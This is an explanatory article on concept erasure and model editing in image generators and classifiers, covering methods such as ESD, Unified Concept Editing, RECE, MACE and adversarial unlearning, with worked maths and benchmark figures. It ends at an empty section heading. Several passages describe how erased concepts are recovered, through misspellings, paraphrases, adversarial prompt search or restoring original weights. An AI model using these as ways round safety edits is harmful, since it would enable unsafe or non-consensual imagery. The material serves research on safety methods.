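# Whether concept erasure and model editing improve the safety of vision systems

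## What are concept erasure and model editing, and what would count as making a system safer?

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style, or a cartoon character. The unwanted concept is called the target concept, and those the generator should still draw as before are the retained concepts. Model editing is a wider term for a small, targeted change to a trained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or to its internal activity, without a fresh training run. Many erasure methods are forms of model editing. Engineers also edit image classifiers, usually to correct a known error that affects one group of people or one kind of picture.

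A generator makes pictures from typed requests, such as "a watercolour of a fishing boat". A classifier sorts existing pictures, as a phone's photo library does when it finds every picture of a dog. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a classifier chooses from a bounded and usually fixed set of labels. Editing it may change an answer from cat to dog, but not the list of possible answers. An engineer can test an edited classifier on labelled pictures and count the mistakes. A generator has no such list, and after editing it has to handle requests that nobody has written yet.

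Image generators learn unwanted concepts from their training data. Developers train them on so many pictures and captions from the web that exhaustive filtering is difficult. As a result, according to *VisualErase* (2026), the trained models can reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit content.

### From words to a picture

Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left.

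The text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. In Stable Diffusion this encoder typically comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

The vectors then influence the picture through cross-attention layers, which sit inside the denoising network. Each location in the half-made picture supplies a query, and each word supplies a key and a value, all of them vectors again. The layer compares every query with every key, turns the scores into proportions, and gives each location a blend of the values in those proportions. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, write it as

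$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that makes the proportions add up to one. In a picture of a boat on a lake, the locations where the hull is forming should draw mainly on the word "boat".

Self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, also help draw objects, though. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention contributed car features whether or not the word was there. An edit confined to cross-attention can therefore break the link between a word and a thing but leave intact much of what the network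 uses to draw the thing.

The program draws a picture by repeatedly removing noise. During training, it adds noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture, its caption and the step number. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of what the network predicts, and repeats this for perhaps fifty steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result into pixels.

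Left to itself, this process follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained one network both with and without the condition, by blanking out the condition at random during training. At each step the network can then make two predictions, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+w\,\bigl[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

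Here z_t is the noisy picture at step t, c is the encoded prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and ε is the predicted noise. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and w is the weight on that difference. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, a weight of 0 ignores the prompt, a weight of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and a larger weight also pushes the picture away from what the model would have drawn unprompted. For example, if the empty prompt gives 2 for one number in the picture and the real prompt gives 3, a weight of 7 gives 2 + 7 × 1 = 9. (Ho and Salimans's w is one less than the w used here.) Higher weights improve quality but reduce variety. Reversing the sign of the bracket steers a picture away from a concept, and some erasure methods build on this.

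In the newer flow-matching models, the network predicts a velocity, which the program follows along a smooth path from noise to picture (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). The starting noise determines the whole path, which makes the training objective simpler and generation faster, according to *Value Flows* (2025).

### How a good average can hide a bad group

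A classifier works in the other direction, from picture to word. Its layers turn the pixels into features, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that vary with things like fur, curved edges or a green background. For each label, the last layer multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the classifier picks the label with the highest total. Training adjusts the weights to predict the right label, so if nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the "green background" feature gets a positive weight for "cow".

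That is a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature goes with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. A model that relies on the feature makes more errors on the subpopulation (a recognisable part of the data, such as one sex, one hospital or one kind of background) for which the correlation fails. The invented figures below are for a classifier that tells cows from camels.

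| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Camels on sand | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Camels on grass | 100 | 87 | 87% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 95%, but it gets two in five of the cows on sand wrong. Worst-group accuracy shows this failure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines it in the standard way, as the lowest accuracy in any group. Here it is 60%. The worst group is often also the smallest, so the estimate can be imprecise. With 50 pictures, one standard error is about seven percentage points.

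Real benchmarks look much like the invented one. Researchers made Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training on this data gave an average accuracy of 90.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%. The figures fell to 74.8% and 46.4% when the training set contained no birds on the "wrong" background.

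Groups of people can be just as uneven in size. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use for predicting hair colour. *SAGE* (2026) counts 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the CelebA training set. Blond men are less than 1% of the whole set, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong with little effect on its average accuracy.

### Cleaning data, filtering and unlearning

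Concept erasure is different from filtering the training data, another way to keep unwanted content out of generated pictures, which developers have to do before they train the model. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, they removed explicit images from the data and trained a model from scratch, which took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, a nudity detector still flagged 417 pictures from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

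That comparison mixes many changes at once. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the data by training the same flow-matching generator several times and varying only the training pictures. With 5% unsafe pictures in the data, 28.2% of the outputs for adversarial prompts (prompts meant to draw out unsafe content) were unsafe. With none, the figure was still 18.3%. In case the filter had missed some unsafe pictures, they removed every picture that any of four safety classifiers flagged and trained again. The share of unsafe outputs across the whole test fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They conclude that the generator can put unsafe scenes together from harmless parts. Cleaning the data helps, without measurably reducing quality, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept is absent.

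A safety filter is a separate program that blocks prompts, uploaded images or finished pictures without changing the image generator. The first public Stable Diffusion came with one, but its code was also public, so users could simply switch the filter off. Gandikota and colleagues proposed erasure as a solution, since changing the model's weights leaves no separate filter to disable. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) also counts methods that only intervene while the generator runs as erasure. Someone with a private copy of the model can leave those out as easily as a filter.

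Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's photographs after that person has asked for deletion. The reference method is to retrain the model without those examples. Engineers can't list the examples to remove for a style or the appearance of nudity, because the model learns these from a large and unknown part of the data. Even if they could, removing the examples might not be enough. Bogen and colleagues note that a generator retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something very like the character. "Unlearning" now often covers suppressing outputs as well, so a company that says its model has "unlearned" something could mean that it removed the influence of training data or that it suppressed certain outputs.

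### Whom the edit has to stop

How strong an edit must be depends on who is using the model. Some users don't want the concept and encounter it only by accident. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses 50 prompts that each combine a country's name with the word "body". These prompts are harmless as language but are known to reliably produce nude pictures. By contrast, Friedrich and colleagues got about 1% unsafe pictures from 1,000 safe prompts regardless of the training data, which they attributed to classifier noise. The findings are compatible because they concern different generators and prompts, and together they suggest that accidents cluster around certain innocent phrases. Since users who encounter the concept by accident aren't trying to get around the edit, even a shallow edit may do a lot of good.

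Someone who asks a hosted service for the concept is harder to stop, because that person can reword the request and try again, but the operator keeps the weights and can put filters around an edited model. Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, showed what can happen when safeguards fail. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have it alter photographs of real people with a few words, and at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were made and spread on the platform, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). On November 23, 2026, two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, arguing that they had avoided safeguards when they designed the chatbot, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first days of December.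 In these cases the user supplied the victim's photograph, so a test that uses only text prompts would have missed the problem.

A person who holds a model's weights can run and change it without going through an operator, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two public repositories and found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% targeted women, and many carried labels that pointed to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without consent. Most were LoRAs, small add-on sets of weights that modify a model. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes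 on a consumer-grade computer.

Those figures count models, and nobody knows how many pictures people made with them. Some of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram, so the base model had probably learned little or nothing about their faces, and the makers of the LoRAs added them. Erasing celebrities from the base model would not have helped these people, though erasing nudity might have if the erasure survived further training.

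### What "safer" can mean

The usual evidence for an erasure method is a lower hit rate, the share of generated images in which a detector or a person finds the target concept. Friedrich and colleagues define the equivalent quantity for unsafe content as

$$q_G(\theta;\pi)=\Pr_{t\sim\pi,\;y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid t)}\bigl[G(y)=1\bigr]$$

The rate is how often the judge G flags a picture y that the generator f, with weights θ, makes from a prompt t drawn from a collection π. It therefore depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the weights. For the same generator, four safety classifiers gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3%, although they agreed on which of the main training sets gave the safer model.

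The choice of prompts matters as much. Studies of nudity mostly use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced. They are real prompts from Stable Diffusion users, chosen because they were likely to produce inappropriate pictures, and many contain no explicit word. I2P is therefore a better test of accidents and loosely worded requests than of determined attacks. On these prompts, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) cut detections of nude body parts from 646 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 15, though a count of body parts is not strictly a hit rate. Gandikota and colleagues had reported 796 *pictures* with exposed parts for the same generator and prompts. The count of parts should be higher than the count of pictures, since one picture can show several parts, but it is lower. The detector settings or the sampling presumably differed, so numbers from different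 papers shouldn't be compared without checking how they were produced.

It is a much bigger claim to say that the model can no longer produce the concept, because that covers every prompt, every uploaded picture and, for an open-weight model, every easy modification. No sample of prompts can establish it. Even if none of a generator's 4,703 test pictures showed the concept, the true rate on prompts of that kind could be up to about 0.06%, or some 600 pictures in a million, and the sample doesn't measure the rate on other kinds of prompts. Gandikota and colleagues made the bigger claim in 2023, writing that users could not get around their method even with access to the weights. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that has lost a concept from one that still has it but avoids producing it. An ordinary prompt test may not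 tell the two apart.

Whether fewer people are harmed depends on what happens outside the model. Bogen and colleagues distinguish a model from its outputs, and its outputs from the uses people make of them. Friedrich and colleagues warn that their unsafe rates are not evidence that a model generates images that are illegal anywhere. They could not lawfully have tested for the worst illegal images. An incomplete erasure can still reduce harm, for example when a shallow edit spares people unpleasant images they didn't expect. Harm can also stay the same after a perfect erasure if the people who want the erased content download another generator.

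Classifiers present the same difficulty. An edit may raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds while the classifier still relies on the background in another setting. Even a better prediction helps a person only if someone acts on it well. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a score that predicts whether a defendant will offend again, which is separate from what a magistrate does with it at a bail hearing.

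## How is a concept removed from an image generator?

Kim and Qi sort erasure methods by how they remove a concept. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, closed-form editing calculates new weights from a formula, and run-time methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene during image generation. Researchers built most of the early methods, from 2022 to 2024, for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer generators work differently, and current methods are largely adaptations of those early ideas.

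### Fine-tuning

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, is still a common starting point. It takes the probability that the original model gives to a picture x and divides it by how likely the concept c is, given that picture:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here θ* stands for the original weights, θ for the edited ones, and η for the strength of the edit. Suppose two pictures are equally likely under the original model, and the probability that the picture shows a Van Gogh is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With η = 1, the second picture becomes nine times as likely as the first.

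Nobody can calculate these probabilities for whole pictures. But Bayes' rule turns the formula into one about predicted noise, which the network does supply:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the training target: the prediction for an empty prompt minus η times the direction that the concept adds. This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. In the earlier example, where the empty prompt gave 2 and the real prompt gave 3, an edit with η = 1 should make the network predict 2 − 1 = 1 for the real prompt.

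Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that can change. The changing copy partly denoises a picture of the concept. The frozen copy then makes two predictions for that partly denoised picture, one with the concept's name and one without. The program combines these into a target and adjusts the changing copy to move its prediction towards that target. Gandikota and colleagues did this 1,000 times, with one picture each time. They needed only a short phrase such as "nudity", not photographs or artworks, because the model generated its own training material.

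"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tests two versions of its method, which change different weights. ESD-x changes only cross-attention, and ESD-u changes only the rest of the denoising network. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x removed his style from images whose prompts named him and hardly changed other painters' styles. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in other painters' styles. The paper therefore recommends ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it.

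ESD pushes the picture away from the target without specifying what should replace it. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had the user choose a replacement, the anchor concept. For Grumpy Cat, a famous internet cat, the anchor is simply "cat". Training then minimises the difference between the two predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\bar\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a)\|\,\bigr]$$

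The target prompt is c, the anchor prompt is a, and w_t is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The bar means that training treats the anchor prediction as fixed, so only the prediction for Grumpy Cat changes. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 200 prompts containing the word "cat", produced 1,000 images from them with the original model, and then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", they also trained on the ordinary cat prompts to stop the anchor from drifting. The edit took about five minutes per concept.

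A simpler variant applies ordinary training to Grumpy Cat prompts paired with pictures of random cats, but it learned more slowly and disturbed related concepts more. The choice of weights also mattered. When Kumari and colleagues changed only the name's vector in the text encoder, a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought Grumpy Cat back, but this did not happen when they edited cross-attention.

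### Calculating the new weights

A cross-attention layer computes a word's key and value by multiplying the word's vector by two matrices. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced those matrices without any training. For each old matrix W₀, their method finds the new matrix W that minimises

$$\sum_i\|Wc_i-W_0a_i\|^2+\sum_j\|Wp_j-W_0p_j\|^2$$

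The first sum measures how far each target c_i still is from its anchor a_i, and the second measures how much the edit disturbs the retained concepts p_j. This is a least-squares problem, the kind that fits a line through scattered points, and it has an exact solution:

$$W=W_0\Bigl(\sum_i a_ic_i^{T}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{T}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{T}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The calculation takes less than a minute and needs only words as input. For an artist the anchor can be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. If a name is split into several tokens, the edit applies to the last one. An earlier method, TIME, penalised all changes to the matrix equally, so an edit to "doctor" could also affect "teacher". The list of retained concepts was meant to prevent such side effects.

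An invented example with two-number vectors shows what the formula does. Let the old matrix be the identity, which leaves every vector as it was. The target, "Van Gogh", is (1, 0), and the anchor, "painting", is (0, 1). The retained list contains one painter, "Monet", at (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

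The new matrix has the columns (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.25). It sends "Van Gogh" exactly to "painting" and leaves "Monet" unchanged. "Gauguin", at (0.8, 0.6), isn't on either list, but the matrix moves it to (0.45, 0.95), an unintended loss of almost half of its first coordinate. A paraphrase such as "the painter of The Starry Night", at (0.9, 0.44), goes to (0.33, 1.01). It keeps about a third of its first coordinate, so some of Van Gogh remains.

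The obvious remedy for Gauguin is to add him to the retained list. The last column of the table shows the result of solving the problem again with both painters on the list.

| Words | Before the edit | Monet retained | Monet and Gauguin retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (target) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.07, 0.93) |
| Monet | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.76, 0.64) |
| Gauguin | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) | (0.59, 0.81) |
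| Paraphrase of Van Gogh | (0.9, 0.44) | (0.33, 1.01) | (0.46, 0.88) |

Gauguin now moves less, but Monet moves as well, and the paraphrase keeps half of its first coordinate instead of a third. Least squares minimises only the total error, so when the requests conflict, it spreads the error among them. Real word vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which leaves more room to avoid such conflicts, but a painter's vector still overlaps with those of closely related concepts.

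*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a retained concept overlaps with the target by λ, in a measure that takes the listed concepts into account, the edit moves that concept at least λ times as far as it moves the target. The same arithmetic applies to unlisted concepts. In the first edit above, Gauguin's overlap is 0.35, and the edit moves him 35% as far as it moves Van Gogh.

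Their own method, a successor to Unified Concept Editing, allows only changes that have no effect at all on the listed concepts, though it still doesn't guarantee that unlisted ones stay the same. It can also choose the anchor automatically, by keeping the part of the target's vector that a set of safe concepts can account for. The edit takes a few seconds. In the example, it would produce the same matrix as before if only Monet were listed, but it couldn't change anything if both painters were, because every vector there, including Van Gogh's, is a mixture of those two.

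The formula also needs an inverse, which may not exist when the lists contain fewer concepts than the vectors have coordinates. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that a small penalty on changing the matrix solves this. Its method, another successor, repeats the closed-form update until the matrix is sparse, meaning that many of its entries are zero.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked for whatever a first edit had left behind. Their method, RECE, starts with Unified Concept Editing and then calculates the input c′ that comes closest to reproducing the target's old keys and values in the edited model:

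$$c'=\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_l W_l^{T}W_l\Bigr)^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_l W_l^{T}W_{0,l}\Bigr)c$$

The sums run over the matrices in all the cross-attention layers. For the first edit in the worked example, with λ = 0, c′ is (−0.33, 1.33). The edited matrix turns that vector into (1, 0), which is what "Van Gogh" produced before the edit. RECE erases the new vector in the same way and then looks for the next one. It runs three rounds for nudity and one for a style. Without the λ term, erasing these vectors badly damaged unrelated pictures. The term is meant to limit this damage by keeping c′ short, since erasing a shorter vector changes the matrix less. The process takes about three seconds.

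Erasing many concepts at once creates another difficulty. The text encoder mixes information between words, so a concept leaves traces in the words around it. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector that marks the end of the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. To erase "airplane", MACE first uses a closed-form edit to give the surrounding words the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky".

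Next, MACE trains a separate LoRA for each concept. The original model generates eight images of the concept, a segmentation program marks where the object is, and training lowers the attention scores between the target word and those regions. Training concentrates on the later steps of image generation. In the early steps a portrait is only a vague face, so changing those steps to erase the actor Paul Walker could also degrade images of every other celebrity named Paul.

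A final closed-form calculation merges the LoRAs by solving for one matrix that gives each erased phrase the same output as its own LoRA did. This replaces simple averaging, which made the LoRAs interfere with one another. Lu, Wang and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts this way.

### Lowering the concept's likelihood

A cruder approach is to train the model to be bad at the target. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is the error in the predicted noise. Gradient ascent raises it on pictures of the target. Kumari and colleagues tried this first and used it as their baseline:

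$$\min_\theta\ \max\bigl(1-\mathcal{L}(x,c),\,0\bigr)+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|$$

The first term has no further effect once the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the target's pictures x reaches 1. The second penalizes large changes to the weights. The model still got worse at generating closely related concepts, which is unsurprising because any bad prediction raises the loss, and the weight penalty applies equally to weights needed for other cats and weights used only for Grumpy Cat.

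Task vectors reach a similar goal by a detour. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first trained the model to produce the unwanted concept and then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^*-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta^*)$$

If the extra training moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, an edit with α = 1 subtracts that change from the original weight, setting it to 0.42. The training needs examples of the concept and produces an intermediate model that is better at drawing it. This alone could rule out the method for illegal material.

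Subtracting a task vector is appealing because it doesn't depend on any particular prompt. Pham and colleagues searched for input vectors that made an ESD-edited model produce images in Van Gogh's style, and found them across most of the input space, except close to his name. They then experimented with a toy generator of handwritten digits that took eight numbers as its prompt. They erased the digit 0 in two ways, by fine-tuning the model to draw other digits for 0's prompt and by subtracting a task vector. They tested each method on every prompt in a grid; with three possible values for each number, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 prompts. Some prompts still made the fine-tuned model produce a 0 with high probability, and the task vector lowered that probability on both coarser and finer grids.

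Nobody can test every possible prompt for a large generator. Subtracting too strongly also damages the generator's other outputs, so the strength of the subtraction, α, must be chosen carefully. Pham and colleagues chose it with a method called Diverse Inversion, which finds many input vectors that all produce the target concept but differ from one another and from the concept's name. An edit that suppresses the concept for the whole set is more likely to work on untested prompts. They also used the set to help decide which weights to leave unchanged.

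### Training against attacks

RECE already looks for its own failures and repairs them, though with formulas instead of training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, did it with full adversarial training, which researchers had long used to protect image classifiers. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between an attack and a repair. The attack changes a few pieces of the target prompt c and looks for the version whose prediction in the edited model comes closest to the original model's prediction for c:

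$$c_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c}\ \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)\|^2$$

The repair then applies the ESD loss to that prompt, and adds a term for a set of harmless prompts r:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_{\text{adv}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,r)\|^2$$

The second term keeps the edited model close to the original on harmless prompts. A version without it resisted attacks better than plain ESD but made ordinary pictures noticeably worse.

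Most earlier methods changed the denoising network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better on the text encoder, where it made the model more resistant to attack and did less damage to ordinary pictures. Different Stable Diffusion models can also share one hardened encoder. However, anyone who runs the model privately can put the original encoder back.

STEREO (2025) also searches for remaining traces of a concept and erases them, according to *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026). *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstood an attack that defeated other hardened methods, but picture quality suffered. SuMa itself treats a concept as a set of directions instead of a single vector. It maps that set onto the directions of a similar concept, so a prompt for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. Using a similar replacement should disturb nearby concepts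 less.

### Steering without changing the weights

*Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced the best-known run-time method in 2022. At every step the network makes a third prediction, this time for a text c_s that describes unsafe content, and the program subtracts part of what that text adds:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+w\,\bigl[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon(z_t,c_s)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing))\bigr]$$

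With the earlier predictions of 2 and 3 and a weight of 7, ordinary guidance gave 9. If the prediction for the unsafe text is 2.5 and μ is 1, the result falls to 2 + 7 × (1 − 0.5) = 5.5. Safe Latent Diffusion sets μ separately for each number in the picture, and sets it to zero where the prompt isn't leading towards the unsafe content. It needs no training and no example pictures, but generating each picture takes more computation. ESD uses much the same subtraction as a training target, so the change is stored in the weights and doesn't have to be computed again for every picture.

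### Flow-matching and autoregressive generators

Many of these methods assume features of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that newer generators don't share. The most obvious difference is that flow-matching models predict a velocity instead of noise. This is also the easiest difference to deal with. Grebe and colleagues write the ESD target for velocities by replacing each ε with a v.

Differences in architecture cause more trouble. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt enters through separate cross-attention layers, and Unified Concept Editing, RECE and MACE all edit the matrices in those layers. FLUX, a leading open-weight flow-matching model, processes words and image patches together in joint attention layers, so a word's vector changes as it passes through the network. A closed-form edit is still possible in FLUX, and Double Projections also works there, but the method used for Stable Diffusion 1.4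 can't be applied unchanged.

FLUX also relies on a text encoder called T5. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that T5's vectors reflect whole sentences more than single words, which makes it harder to measure which concepts are close to the target. Many run-time methods also assume the older kind of sampling, which adds fresh randomness as it goes, whereas flow-matching models usually add none.

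Autoregressive generators predict a picture as a series of tokens (small coded pieces), much as a language model predicts text, rather than by removing noise. MACE cannot work on them because its training needs a denoising schedule, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). Unified Concept Editing can still work if the generator has suitable cross-attention matrices.

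Grebe and colleagues found that the few existing adaptations to flow matching either failed to erase harmful content reliably or erased too much. Their method, GEM, combines the two fine-tuning ideas of 2023. It uses a frozen copy of the model to pull the model being trained towards the anchor, as in concept ablation, and push it away from the target, as in ESD. Training concentrates on the stages of image generation where the pull and push have the most influence. On FLUX, GEM was more than four times as fast as the best previous method.

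EraseAnything++ trains a LoRA on FLUX with an ESD-like loss and an extra term that lowers attention to the target. A language model picks the unrelated concepts that the edit should preserve, since distances between T5 vectors are a poor guide. Fan and colleagues also tackle the conflict between erasing and preserving directly. Let g_e be the update that most improves erasure and g_p the one that most improves preservation. If the two conflict by more than a tolerance τ, the method corrects the update:

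$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\frac{-g_p\cdot g_e-\tau}{\|g_p\|^2}$$

For example, suppose g_e is (1, −1) and g_p is (0, 1), so that the erasure update would fully reverse the preservation update. With a tolerance of 0.2, λ is 0.8 and the corrected update is (1, −0.2). This still erases the concept, and preservation worsens only as much as the tolerance allows. With no tolerance, training can get stuck when the two updates point in opposite directions. Fan and colleagues extended the method to Open-Sora, a video generator, by erasing the concept in a few reference frames and then applying the change to the rest of the video.

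Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, identify a different weakness. Once an edit has changed the first steps of drawing, the later ones start from half-made pictures that may look unlike anything in the training. OPSD-Erase therefore lets the edited model draw from pure noise and corrects it at every half-made picture x_j that it reaches:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\sum_j\tfrac12\,\|\mu_\theta(x_j,c)-\mu_{\theta^*}(x_j,a)\|^2$$

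Here μ is the partly denoised image after the next step, c is the target prompt and a is the anchor prompt. For harmless prompts, the goal is the original model's next step under the same prompt. Since μ can be calculated from either predicted noise or a velocity, the same rule works for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image, a recent flow-matching model. The edit is a LoRA on the attention layers.

Zheng and colleagues tested this diagnosis by measuring how far each step was from the safe one as several edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images. With concept ablation, the error grew as generation moved away from the original model's path. With Unified Concept Editing it was substantial throughout, and with OPSD-Erase it stayed low. This supports their explanation, but the comparison didn't include ESD, which also trains on images partly denoised by the copy being edited. It is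 therefore unclear how much of OPSD-Erase's advantage comes from training on these images and how much from the anchor or from correcting every step. OPSD-Erase also assumes an attacker who rewrites prompts but doesn't train the model further.

Differential Vector Erasure brings run-time steering to flow matching. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, subtract the velocity for the target from the velocity for an anchor. The difference Δv points from the unwanted concept to the safe one. At each step the program measures how far the user's own velocity points in that direction:

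$$s=\frac{v_{\text{user}}\cdot\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}$$

A strongly negative s means the picture is moving toward the target. The program adds γ(τ − s) in the safe direction only if s falls below a threshold τ, because correcting every picture would damage unrelated ones. With the settings used on FLUX, τ = −15 and γ = 3, a score of −20 leads to a correction of 3 × 5 = 15, which raises it to −5, while a score of −10 is left unchanged.

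The method needs two extra predictions per step for each erased concept, but averaging Δv over sample prompts in advance or skipping the last steps reduces the computation. It also works when a user uploads a picture for editing, even if the unwanted concept is in the picture and not in the prompt.

*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts steering to Infinity, an autoregressive generator that starts with a single token for the whole picture, then predicts finer and finer grids of tokens. In the coarse grids, one token may cover both a naked body and the beach behind it, so changing the token also changes the beach. To limit such side effects, ScaleErasure skips the first two grids, which fix the overall layout, and the finest ones, which only add detail. In the remaining grids, it changes only the places that match "nudity" better than they match unrelated words such as "sky".

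Each token in Infinity consists of separate bits, so the program can go further and alter only some of them. It picks those for which the user's prompt and the unsafe concept give nearly the same scores, and replaces their scores with

$$\ell=\ell(\varnothing)+\beta\,\bigl[\ell(\text{safe})-\ell(\text{unsafe})\bigr]$$

where ℓ is the score that decides whether a bit is 0 or 1 and β is the guidance weight. A picture took 2.54 seconds instead of 2.33. Without stopping before the finest grids, it would have taken 3.15.

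## How well do edited generators suppress the concept, and what else do they lose?

Researchers measure suppression either by the hit rate or by the erasure proportion, which is the share of the original hits that the edit removed:

$$EP=\frac{N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

If the judge flags 200 pictures from the original model and 50 from the edited one, the erasure proportion is 75%. A negative value means the edited model produced more of the concept than the original did.

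### Prompts and judges

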